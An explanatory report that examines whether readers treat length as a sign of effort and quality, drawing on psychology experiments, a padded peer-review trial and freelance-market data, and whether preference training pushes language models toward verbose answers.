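# Verbosity as a Proxy for Effort: Why Human Writers and Language Models Produce Too Many Words

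## Length, effort and quality, and the argument that links them

Verbosity, or padding, means words that a writer could remove without loss to the intended reader. People have long complained of it in essays, reports and letters, and chatbot users now complain of it in language models. Both cases may have the same cause. Readers who cannot easily judge a piece of work may instead judge the effort behind it, and may judge that effort by the length of the text. People who write for such readers therefore have a reason to write more than the readers need, and a company that trains a language model on such readers' choices may end up with a model that also writes too much.

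The explanation links separate claims about readers, writers, buyers and machines, and some may be true while others are false. Testing them requires distinguishing four things that people often conflate when they call a piece of writing "thorough".

### Four things that come apart

Length is the amount of text, usually measured in words for people's writing and in tokens for language models. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies also charge for a model's work by the token. Verbosity is the part of the length that could be cut without loss. Effort is the time and thought that went into the text, including reading, checking and cutting that the reader doesn't see. Quality is how well the text serves the reader's purpose, which for an answer to a question means roughly that it is correct, clear and sufficient. Length is the only one of the four that a reader can see at a glance.

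Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice that stood on the kitchen counter overnight. Here is an answer in 20 words:

> No. Throw it away. Rice left at room temperature overnight can make you ill, and reheating it will not help.

Here is one in 120 words, nearly all of which a cook could use:

> No, it needs to be thrown away. Rice left at room temperature overnight can make you ill, even if you reheat it. Uncooked rice often carries spores of a bacterium, Bacillus cereus, that survive boiling. In warm, damp rice the spores germinate, and the bacteria multiply and can produce a toxin that ordinary cooking does not destroy. Leftover rice cools quickly when spread on a shallow tray, and it should go in the fridge within an hour. It should be eaten within a day and reheated only once, until it steams all the way through. If you have already eaten some, any vomiting or diarrhoea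 usually starts within a day and soon passes. If it doesn't pass, that is a reason to see a doctor.

And here are another 120 words:

> Great question! Food safety is an important topic, and many people wonder about leftover rice. When it comes to eating rice that has sat out overnight, there are several important things to keep in mind. The short answer is no: you should throw it away. Rice left at room temperature overnight can make you ill, and reheating it will not help. In other words, rice that has sat out all night is not safe to eat, even if you heat it up again. It is always wise to be careful with food, since nobody wants to fall ill. To sum up, rice left out overnight should go in the bin. When in doubt, throw it out, and always stay safe!

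Classifying what the words do distinguishes the two long answers, which a word count cannot do. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorts the tokens of a model's answer into categories that include the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, and redundant information such as closing summaries and rephrasings. In the useful version, 20 words give the minimal answer, 35 explain it and 65 add advice. The padded version gives the same minimal answer, then rephrases it twice and surrounds it with remarks that would suit any question about food. Brevity doesn't guarantee quality either, since the scheme also applies the label "minimal answer" to wrong answers, such as an even shorter one telling the cook to eat the rice.

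Any measure of padding depends on the baseline chosen. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses the "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and counts how far a model's output exceeds it. Both long answers about rice exceed that baseline by 100 words. The count measures padding only where a short answer is all that anyone wants, so the benchmark includes only prompts of that kind. *ConCISE* (2025) defines conciseness as using the fewest words without sacrificing accuracy. Taken literally, that definition would also penalize the advice about trays and fridges, since the 20-word answer is accurate without it.

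In this report, whether a text is verbose depends on its reader. Someone holding a pan of leftover rice over the bin needs only 20 words, and even the explanation of spores is padding for them. Someone who leaves rice out every week would lose something if the writer cut that explanation. This definition makes verbosity harder to measure, because two honest judges can disagree about who the reader is, but it avoids treating every long text as bad.

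Readers also can't tell from these texts how much effort went into them. The 20 words might come from a cook who already knew the answer or from someone who spent an hour checking it.

### Pascal's apology and Mollick's office

Cutting takes work, so a shorter text can take more effort than a longer one. The best-known statement of this comes from the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal, in the sixteenth of his *Provincial Letters*, a series of polemics against the Jesuits. In a postscript, he admitted that the letter was longer than usual and had followed the previous one sooner than usual, and he blamed a lack of time for both. In the standard English translation, he says the letter was long "simply because I had no leisure to make it shorter". Later writers have credited the remark to half a dozen other people, among them Cicero, Benjamin Franklin and Winston Churchill.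 Quote Investigator's *If I Had More Time, I Would Have Written a Shorter Letter* (2012) finds some of these attributions spurious and others well supported, but traces the first known English version to a 1657 translation of Pascal's French.

Pascal was comparing the letter he sent with the shorter version he would have sent after more revision. In that comparison, the extra length was a sign of less work. His remark does not imply that short texts generally take more work than long ones; a one-line note usually takes a minute. What a reader can infer from length therefore depends on what else the reader knows, especially how much the writer had to say.

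In offices, people commonly infer effort from length. Ethan Mollick, a business-school academic, observed in *What can be done in 59 seconds*, a 2024 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that the measurable output of many people in organisations is words, and that organisations use those words as a proxy for qualities that are harder to observe. "The number of words is an indicator of effort", he wrote, while the quality of the words indicates intelligence and freedom from error indicates care. His example is a middle manager's weekly report on a large project, which may matter less for its contents than as a sign that the manager has talked to the right people and monitored the project. A senior manager could see at a glance whether the report looked substantial and read well. Mollick thinks this worked well enough until office software began to write such reports on request.

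An earlier post, *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*, applies the same reasoning to letters of recommendation. A good letter takes a professor a long time, and that time is part of the letter's value because it shows support for the student. Mollick describes working life as he sees it and offers no measurements. His description shows that the proxy has two steps. The senior manager infers effort from the look and length of the report, then infers from the effort that the project is in good hands. Either inference could be wrong on its own, because the manager who wrote the report may have padded it, or may have worked hard and still misread the project.

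A proxy of this kind also tends to become less reliable once people know about it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, take their wording of it from Strathern's 1997 discussion of examination performance. Goodhart's own, narrower version, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Long reports might track hard work quite well in an office where nobody pays attention to their length. If promotions start to depend on length, people who have not done the work can lengthen their reports too, and the correlation weakens.

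### How developers make a chat model

The same problem can arise in training language models, because one stage optimises a score that stands in for human judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these systems in stages. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths called weights. In pretraining, they run enormous quantities of text through the network, have it predict each next token, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to improve its predictions.

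A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Later training can therefore also shorten text, in this case by teaching the model where an answer ends.

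The next stage is training on example answers. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Further training on these conversations makes the model reply like the examples, at about their usual length.

Then the developer collects comparisons. OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked out a message the model had written, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. People who do this work are called annotators. Their choices become preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the answer the annotator preferred. Annotators need not explain their choices, so the label is the same whether the preferred answer was more accurate, friendlier or just longer.

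Annotators cannot rank every answer a model will ever produce, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set out the usual formula for turning two such numbers into a prediction. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

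$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The formula has no term for length, but if longer answers win more often in the data, for whatever reason, the reward model can improve its fit by scoring them higher.

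The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour drifts from what it was after training on the example answers, because unrestrained optimisation can produce text that scores well but reads badly. The comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The score is a proxy for what annotators like, which is itself a proxy for what is good for users.

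RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, but it is now one of several training methods. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with a known answer, so human preferences don't affect the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while a model is in use, which lets it generate intermediate steps before its final answer. A current model's long answers may therefore have causes other than annotators' preferences.

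### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Readers who cannot easily check the quality of a text infer it from the effort that seems to have gone into it, and infer the effort from the length.
2. The inference often fails, because a writer can add length without doing the work.
3. People who expect readers to judge them this way produce more than those readers need.
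4. Buyers of AI systems, and the annotators whose comparisons train them, judge AI output in the same way when they choose.
5. Training and competition between companies turn those choices into longer output.

The first of these contains two inferences, from length to effort and from effort to quality, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The effort heuristic is psychologists' term for judging a thing's quality by the work that seems to have gone into it. A reader could use that heuristic and still take a long report as a sign of haste, as Pascal expected his readers to. Readers may also have better cues than length, such as the writer's track record, or be able to check the work itself.

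How much effort it takes to add length depends on the circumstances. If every extra page required extra research, readers who rewarded length would be rewarding research, and there would be little to object to. Even where readers reward easily added length, page limits, editors or laziness may keep writers from adding it. Overlong writing can also have other causes. Pascal's letter to the Jesuits was too long because he was in a hurry, and nothing in his apology suggests that he hoped to impress them with its length.

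Extending the argument from people to language models requires separate evidence, because the buyer of an AI system, the annotator who compares its answers and the user who reads them are often three different people. A buyer may decide on price or test results without reading much output. An annotator may have detailed instructions and enough time to check facts. Annotators may also have a good reason to prefer longer answers, since Singhal and colleagues point out that these may be more informative. In the rice example, an annotator who picked the useful 120-word answer over the bare 20-word one would be choosing it for its advice. Only a preference for the padded version over the short one would show length bias, a tendency to favour longer answers more than their content justifies.

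Finally, annotators could have that bias without its reaching the finished model, if developers noticed and corrected for it or if customers who pay by the token pushed for shorter answers. Models could also pad their answers for reasons unrelated to anyone's taste, so finding that chatbots are wordy would not by itself confirm the argument. Finding that office workers pad their reports would neither support nor weaken the claims about AI.

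## Do readers take length as a sign of effort and quality?

Psychologists have directly tested whether people infer quality from effort, usually by telling them how long something took to make. The evidence on length comes mostly from research on persuasion and peer review, in which experimenters did not ask readers about effort. A finding that readers favour longer texts therefore does not show why they do.

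### Telling people how long something took

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) ran three experiments in which they changed only how long they told people an object had taken to make. In one, participants rated how good a poem was and how much they liked it, and guessed what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those who believed the poet had spent 18 hours on the poem gave it higher ratings and a higher price than those who believed he had spent four.

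Another experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* had taken four hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the opposite. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had taken longer. Participants who called themselves art experts seemed to rely on the stated hours as much as novices did.

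The remaining experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. For the last piece, half the participants read that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it and half read that he had spent 15, and the longer time again led to higher ratings. Some participants saw a sharp picture and others a blurred one. The stated hours affected ratings more among those who saw the blurred picture, which fits the premise, since they had less other information to judge by.

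The poem experiment is the only one about writing, and it has replicated least well. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it again on Prolific, a similar site, with mixed results.

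The effect may be inconsistent because people hold more than one theory about what produces good work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, gave some participants the idea that good art takes effort and others the idea that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. In both versions, participants inferred high quality from high effort only when they had the effort theory in mind. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can construct such rules on the spot, in response to the question they are asked. If that also applies to office writing, a manager who has just been thinking about diligence might admire a report that took a week, while one who has been thinking about talent might think a week was too long.

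Effort is often a reasonable guide to quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* notes that, other things being equal, paintings and papers that receive more time usually turn out better, though inspiration sometimes produces good work quickly. But extra effort can also raise people's opinion of their own work without improving it much. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan. Those in the high-effort condition rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, against 3.95 in the low-effort condition. Twenty-four independent judges rated all 35 slogans on a seven-point scale, and the two groups averaged 2.54 and 2.48, a difference that could easily be chance. The writers in the high-effort condition seem to have rated their slogans higher because they remembered working harder on them.

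### The same story with a different author

A more recent experiment is closer to ordinary reading, because nobody told the participants how long the writing had taken. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or with no author named. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and kept 254. Most of those excluded could not recall the author line afterwards.

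The label greatly changed how much work people thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few huge guesses) was 148 minutes when the story was labelled as human-written, 75 minutes when no author was named and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written. The ratings differed little. On an index that averaged creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the human-labelled stories scored 4.72 out of seven, the AI-labelled ones 4.52 and the unlabelled ones 4.37. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in a sample this small, and the study could not have reliably detected a small effect.

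Yet readers who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more. The correlation between enjoyment and the logarithm of estimated time was 0.29 overall, and 0.37 among people who believed an AI had written the story. Todasco and Cesare read this as support for the effort heuristic. Causation could also run the other way, since people who liked a story may have concluded that it took longer to write.

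Todasco and Cesare's figures allow a rough check of the effort account. If estimated time drives enjoyment at the rate their statistical model implies, the AI label should have lowered enjoyment of one story, *The Endless Summer*, by about one point out of seven relative to the human label. Readers enjoyed it about equally under both labels, at 4.88 for the AI and 4.79 for the human. For the other story, *Firefly Summer*, the model implies a loss of about 0.6 points, which is close to the observed difference between 4.88 for the AI and 5.44 for the human. So the effort account fits *Firefly Summer* but not *The Endless Summer*, unless the AI label had some separate advantage that offset the predicted loss. Todasco and Cesare say the next step is to manipulate perceived effort directly.

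These experiments make it plausible that people take effort as a sign of quality, though not consistently. People seem most likely to do so when they have little else to judge by and when something has prompted them to think about effort. Someone reading an actual text has at least some other evidence of its quality.

### Judging work by the size of the pile

Outside experiments, readers seldom learn how many hours a text took. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a study of labels on short-form content, describes perceived effort as something viewers infer from the cues available, because they rarely see the work being done. Length is an obvious candidate, but there is less evidence that people infer effort from amount than from stated hours.

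The closest experiments are in *Judgment by Quantity* (Josephs, Giesler and Silvera, 1994), which Bell summarises in *Can Irrelevant Quantity Information Influence Judgments of Productivity?* Participants put a slash through every letter c in paragraphs of text. The experimenters stopped everyone after five paragraphs, so all had done the same amount, and participants put their finished pages in an outbox. Some participants' pages were attached to journals, which made a much bigger pile. On average, these participants rated their own productivity higher than those whose outboxes held only the loose pages.

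This mistake is striking because the participants had just done the work themselves and knew far more about it than a reader knows about a writer's work. The mistake also seems to depend on seeing the pile. In a later experiment in the same series, the size of the pile affected the ratings only when it was in full view as people made them. The effect looks more like an impression that fades once the pile is out of sight than a considered belief about work. The result may carry over to a senior manager leafing through a thick report, since the manager can also see the bulk. But the participants were judging themselves, the bulk was journals rather than prose, and productivity isn't the same as effort, since someone can feel that a lot got done without feeling that it was hard.

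People can also see effort in a text that they know a machine wrote. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants judged the effort behind human and AI responses separately, and saw more effort in the AI's. The more effort a participant saw in one source relative to the other, the higher they rated its responses. The analysis was exploratory, and human and AI responses differ in many ways, so it can't show that length was what made responses seem effortful. The result also seems at odds with Todasco and Cesare's, whose readers thought Claude had spent six minutes on a story. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since asking how long a program took may remind people how fast programs are, while asking how much effort a reply shows may lead them to look at the reply.

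None of these experiments lengthened a text and then asked readers how hard its author had worked, so they did not directly test the assumption that readers take length as a sign of effort.

### More arguments, or more words for the same arguments

Social psychologists came to study length by asking what makes a message persuasive. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes two ways of reading an argument. In systematic processing, the reader weighs the arguments, while in heuristic processing, the reader saves effort by applying a simple rule, such as trusting experts or agreeing with likeable people. On this view, people are more likely to read carefully when the subject matters to them or when they expect to have to defend their opinion.

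Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, proposed that "length implies strength" could be another of these rules. People may have learned to treat length itself as a sign of strength if the strong arguments they have met were more often long and detailed than the weak ones. A reader who uses this rule infers the quality of an argument directly from its length, without considering the author's effort.

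Some researchers tested the idea by varying the number of arguments. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave people either three arguments or nine. Wood and colleagues report that readers who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with the nine-argument message. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which more arguments seemed to work better on people with little at stake, while for people with a lot at stake the effect depended on how good the arguments were. The same study then compared three and nine arguments again, and raised the stakes for some students by letting them vote on the questions in their own final examination. The number of arguments made no significant difference, whether or not the stakes had been raised. The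 researchers suspected that mentioning the examination had made all the students read diligently.

Chaiken's own results were different. She analysed data from 183 students at the University of Massachusetts, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should change to a trimester system. He gave either two arguments or six, and earlier in the interview he had either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Overall, six arguments moved opinions by 2.67 points on a 15-point scale, and two arguments moved them by 1.47. The difference was statistically reliable only among students who expected to discuss the topic. The other students were influenced by whether they liked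 the speaker.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that careless readers are the ones swayed by quantity, because the direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to the number of arguments gave a p-value of 0.24. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in four even if the groups were really alike. In Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, those with little at stake moved further towards a likeable speaker who gave one argument (4.68 points) than towards an unlikeable one who gave five (2.18 points). A reader in a hurry may well use quantity as a cue, but apparently drops it when a more appealing cue is available.

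Six arguments give a reader more evidence than two, so a student who found six more persuasive may have been responding properly to the additional evidence, just as someone might prefer the longer answer about leftover rice for its advice. To find out whether people respond to length itself, researchers have to add words without adding arguments.

Wood and colleagues came close to doing that. Their 120 participants, psychology students in Milwaukee, first spent two minutes listing their beliefs about preserving the environment and another two listing things they had done about it. The number of items measured how much relevant knowledge they could recall. A week or two later, each read an interview in which a biology student said he was not strongly in favour of preservation and gave three reasons. The reasons were either strong, supported by sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or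 weak, supported by, for example, the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones averaged 83 words in the strong version and 71 in the weak one.

The long and short versions gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated them as similarly strong. But the long versions also contained more detail, so the experiment tested elaboration as much as padding.

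Students who could recall little agreed more with the speaker after reading the long version than the short one. On the 15-point opinion scale, where higher numbers meant more agreement, those who read the strong arguments ended at 4.92 after the long version and 3.59 after the short one. Those who read the weak arguments ended at 5.86 and 4.21. Among students who could recall the most, opinions after the long and short versions were within 0.2 points of each other. Strong arguments persuaded these students more than weak ones.

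The researchers expected this pattern, but the evidence for it is modest. The comparison within the low-knowledge group was significant, but the overall test of whether the effect of length differed among the three knowledge groups was not, with a p-value just under 0.17. Each combination of knowledge, strength and length had only 8 to 14 people.

The students' ratings of the speaker don't support the idea that length persuaded people by improving their view of him. Students overall rated him more expert when his message was long, by a margin at the edge of significance. But the low-knowledge students, whose opinions moved with length, rated his expertise almost the same for the long and short versions, 10.73 against 10.74 with strong arguments and 8.29 against 8.36 with weak ones. The most knowledgeable students, whose opinions did not move, rated him higher when the message was long, 11.67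 against 10.08 with strong arguments and 9.13 against 6.30 with weak ones. This contrast could be noise, because the groups were small and the study found no reliable difference between them on this rating.

### Padded peer reviews

A much larger experiment used text that was close to pure padding. Scientific conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some also ask people to rate the reviews so that they can reward good reviewers. An earlier study at a computer vision conference found that authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful, but longer reviews may really be more helpful. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023; published in PLOS ONE in April 2025) tested whether length itself raises ratings, using reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference.

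The researchers picked one review from each of ten papers and made a longer version by hand, taking care not to improve it. They began each box of the review form with a sentence repeating the box's heading. They also copied the reviewer's summary into the sections on strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings in words, and pasted in the paper's abstract. The originals were roughly 200 to 300 words long (268 on average), and the padded versions were roughly 600 to 850 (755 on average).

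The 458 evaluators had served at the conference as reviewers or as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. They had not handled the paper themselves, but the researchers matched them to papers close to their own work and gave them the paper along with the review. Each evaluator saw only one version of one review, assigned at random, and did not know that the experiment was about length.

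On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. The researchers also compared every score for a padded review with every score for the original of the same review, which gave over 500 pairs per paper, and calculated

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which the padded version scored higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If padding made no difference, $\tau$ would be 0.5. It was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). If ties are split evenly, an evaluator who saw the padded version would therefore give a higher score than one who saw the unpadded version a little under two-thirds of the time. This is a tendency across the scores, and many evaluators were not impressed by the padded version.

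How large a tilt that is depends on how much reviews differ in the first place. In the wider study, which collected 24,638 evaluations of real reviews, Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the underlying quality of review $i$, $b_j$ is how generous evaluator $j$ tends to be, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that one judgement. They estimated the variance of $f_i$ at 0.58, which makes its standard deviation about 0.76 points. The 0.56 points that padding added would therefore lift an average review above roughly three quarters of the others, if evaluators scored quality without error. The comparison is rough, because the ten reviews in the trial were a separate set. The bias was smaller than another that the study found, in that authors scored reviews recommending acceptance of their papers 1.41 points higher than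 comparable reviews recommending rejection.

The wider study also confirms that review quality is hard to judge, as the premise requires. When two evaluators scored the same pair of reviews and neither gave the pair equal scores, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders about 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These evaluators knew the field, which by Wood and colleagues' account should have protected them from being swayed by length. Meta-reviewers showed a smaller effect than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but there were only 124 of them and the confidence intervals overlap. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In the Milwaukee experiment, knowledge protected people's opinions on the environment, but they still rated the long-winded speaker as more expert, and scoring a review is more like rating a speaker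 than changing one's mind about a topic.

The trial used only ten original reviews. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and that nothing depended on their scores, so they may have read less carefully than they would before awarding a prize. Some of the padding may also have been useful. A pasted abstract might help an evaluator who had not yet read the paper, even though it reveals nothing about the reviewer's own thinking. Repeated headings and summaries are harder to defend, and the padded reviews were nearly three times as long as the originals without adding any judgement of the paper. Of the experiments on length described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that readers can reward words that add nothing.

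### Effort, or just more content?

The peer-review trial shows that padding can raise a score, but not that evaluators thought the padded reviews had taken more effort. They may have assumed that a longer review had more in it.

The separate scores for parts of review quality favour the assumption about content. Evaluators rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for complete coverage by 0.83 points, compared with 0.37 for constructive feedback, 0.31 for well-supported judgements and 0.25 for understanding of the paper. An evaluator skimming a form with every box filled could easily conclude that the reviewer had covered everything, without considering how long the reviewer had worked. But padding raised all four scores, which could also have happened because evaluators thought the reviewer was conscientious, or because a good impression of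 the coverage improved their view of the rest.

Wood and colleagues' results point weakly in the same direction. Their participants rated how carefully the speaker had thought out his message, which is about as close as any of the persuasion studies came to measuring perceived effort. The researchers averaged this rating with ratings of how strong, convincing and fair the message was, and length had no significant effect on the average. If the extra words had mainly signalled care, the average should have shown some effect, although averaging might have hidden a small effect on the one item.

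The experiments on poems, paintings and labelled stories isolated the effect of beliefs about effort by keeping the object the same, so they can't show what length does. The experiments on padded reviews and wordy arguments varied length but did not measure how much effort readers inferred from it. A study could address this by giving readers long and short versions of one text and telling some of them that both took an hour to write. Among those readers, the longer version should lose most of its advantage if they use length to estimate effort, but keep it if they assume that longer text has more content.

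Whether readers credit length as a sign of effort or of information matters when they know a machine wrote the text. Todasco and Cesare's readers thought an AI had spent about six minutes on a story. If readers credited length only as a sign of hard work, padding should gain a chatbot little among those who think of its work that way. But readers who assume that more words hold more information would still credit length, which would fit with the greater confidence people place in longer AI explanations. Goldberg and colleagues warn that length bias could make language models look better at peer review than they are.

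## When length is evidence of effort, and when it stops being evidence

The evaluators who gave padded peer reviews higher scores were mistaken, but readers outside experiments may often be right to trust a long text. How often they are wrong depends on how much effort different people need to produce one.

### What a signal has to cost

Economists have a standard model of this problem, first applied to education. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot see how productive applicants will be but can see how much education they have. More education costs applicants time and unpleasantness as well as money. Spence's "critical assumption" is that this cost is lower for more productive applicants. If it were the same for everyone, all applicants would face the same wages and costs and make the same choice, so the employer would learn nothing from it. A costly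 signal is an act that is informative because it costs more for those who lack the quality in question.

His numerical example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount $y$ of education costs $y$ to a member of the first group and $y/2$ to a member of the second, and doesn't change what either is worth. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by stopping partway or by going past $y^*$, so each worker chooses either none or exactly $y^*$. The less productive workers choose none if

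$$1 > 2 - y^*$$

and the more productive ones choose $y^*$ if

$$2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^* > 1$$

Both conditions hold when $1 < y^* < 2$. If $y^*$ is 1.5, for instance, a less productive worker would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, and so does better by skipping it and taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, and so gets the education. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change the rule.

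The same reasoning applies to reports if $y$ is the number of pages. Someone who has done the work can fill pages from notes and results, while someone who hasn't must either do the work or make up the content. As long as making it up is hard enough, long reports come mostly from people who did the work, even if the manager never checks them.

When writing gets easier, this arrangement can change in two ways. If costs fall to a tenth of what they were for both groups, the condition becomes $10 < y^* < 20$. Length still separates the groups, but the more productive workers now have to write ten times as much to distinguish themselves, and somebody has to read it. If instead the cost becomes $y/2$ for both groups, then at $y^* = 1.5$ everyone writes the long report. With equal numbers in each group, the employer is now paying 2 for workers who are worth 1.5 on average, and will sooner or later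 stop paying extra for length. Length stops being a signal when the groups no longer differ in cost, which may or may not happen as writing gets easier.

### The same long report under three assumptions

Spence's groups separate perfectly, but real writers don't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the messier case. If half of all writers are careful, the probability that a long text comes from a careful one is

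$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.5\,a}{0.5\,a + 0.5\,b}$$

where $a$ is the share of careful writers' texts that are long and $b$ is the share for careless writers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Careful writers' texts that are long | Careless writers' texts that are long | Chance the writer is careful, if the text is long | Chance the writer is careful, if the text is short |
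|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length takes work | 70% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Length is cheap | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length is cheap and careful writers cut | 40% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.67 |

In the first situation, a reader who knows nothing else about a text has good reason to trust it more if it is long. In the second, careful writers write as they did before, but length no longer helps the reader judge whether a writer was careful. A reader relying on old experience would expect 78 of every 100 long texts to come from careful writers, but only 50 would. In the third, careful writers have started shortening their drafts, which Pascal said he had no time to do, so length is now evidence that the writer took less care.

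### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Freelance work offers the best data on a change of this kind, because one company's records cover applications, hiring and later ratings. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of \$30 to \$250.

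They used a proposal's fit to the job as the signal, not its length. They had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the posting and understood the goal of the task. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker, they set its scores for tailoring to zero. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the posting and the application, which averaged 88 seconds before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

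In that earlier period, the proposals worked much like education in Spence's model. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding \$26 less. Employers seem to have been right to value higher scores, because among the workers they hired, those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

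Language models then made proposals easier to write. Proposals averaged 89 words before ChatGPT and 111 afterwards, and those generated with the platform's AI tool averaged 155. The average time spent on an application had fallen to 65 seconds by the last months of the data. Among proposals generated with the tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal fell from \$26 to about \$15. Proposal scores no longer predicted which workers would finish with five stars, although time spent still did. On this evidence, effort was as good a guide to the work as before, but employers could no longer judge it from the text.

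Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal by modelling the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to write good proposals, and then simulating the same market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This is partly because more able workers tend to charge more, so they do worse when price is nearly all employers can compare. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, and employers were slightly better off because the savings more than offset the weaker hires. These results are for an extreme case in which text carries no information about the worker.

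*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the actual introduction of the AI tool and reports milder effects. It follows more than five million applications on the same site over eight months of 2023, starting three months before the tool's launch in April. The paper measures tailoring by the overlap in important words between the letter and the job posting, which barely changes with length. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. That doesn't rule out the change Galdin and Silbert simulated, because employers could hire as many people as before and still choose worse ones. Workers used the tool for only 17 per cent of applications,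 so employers had not lost the signal entirely.

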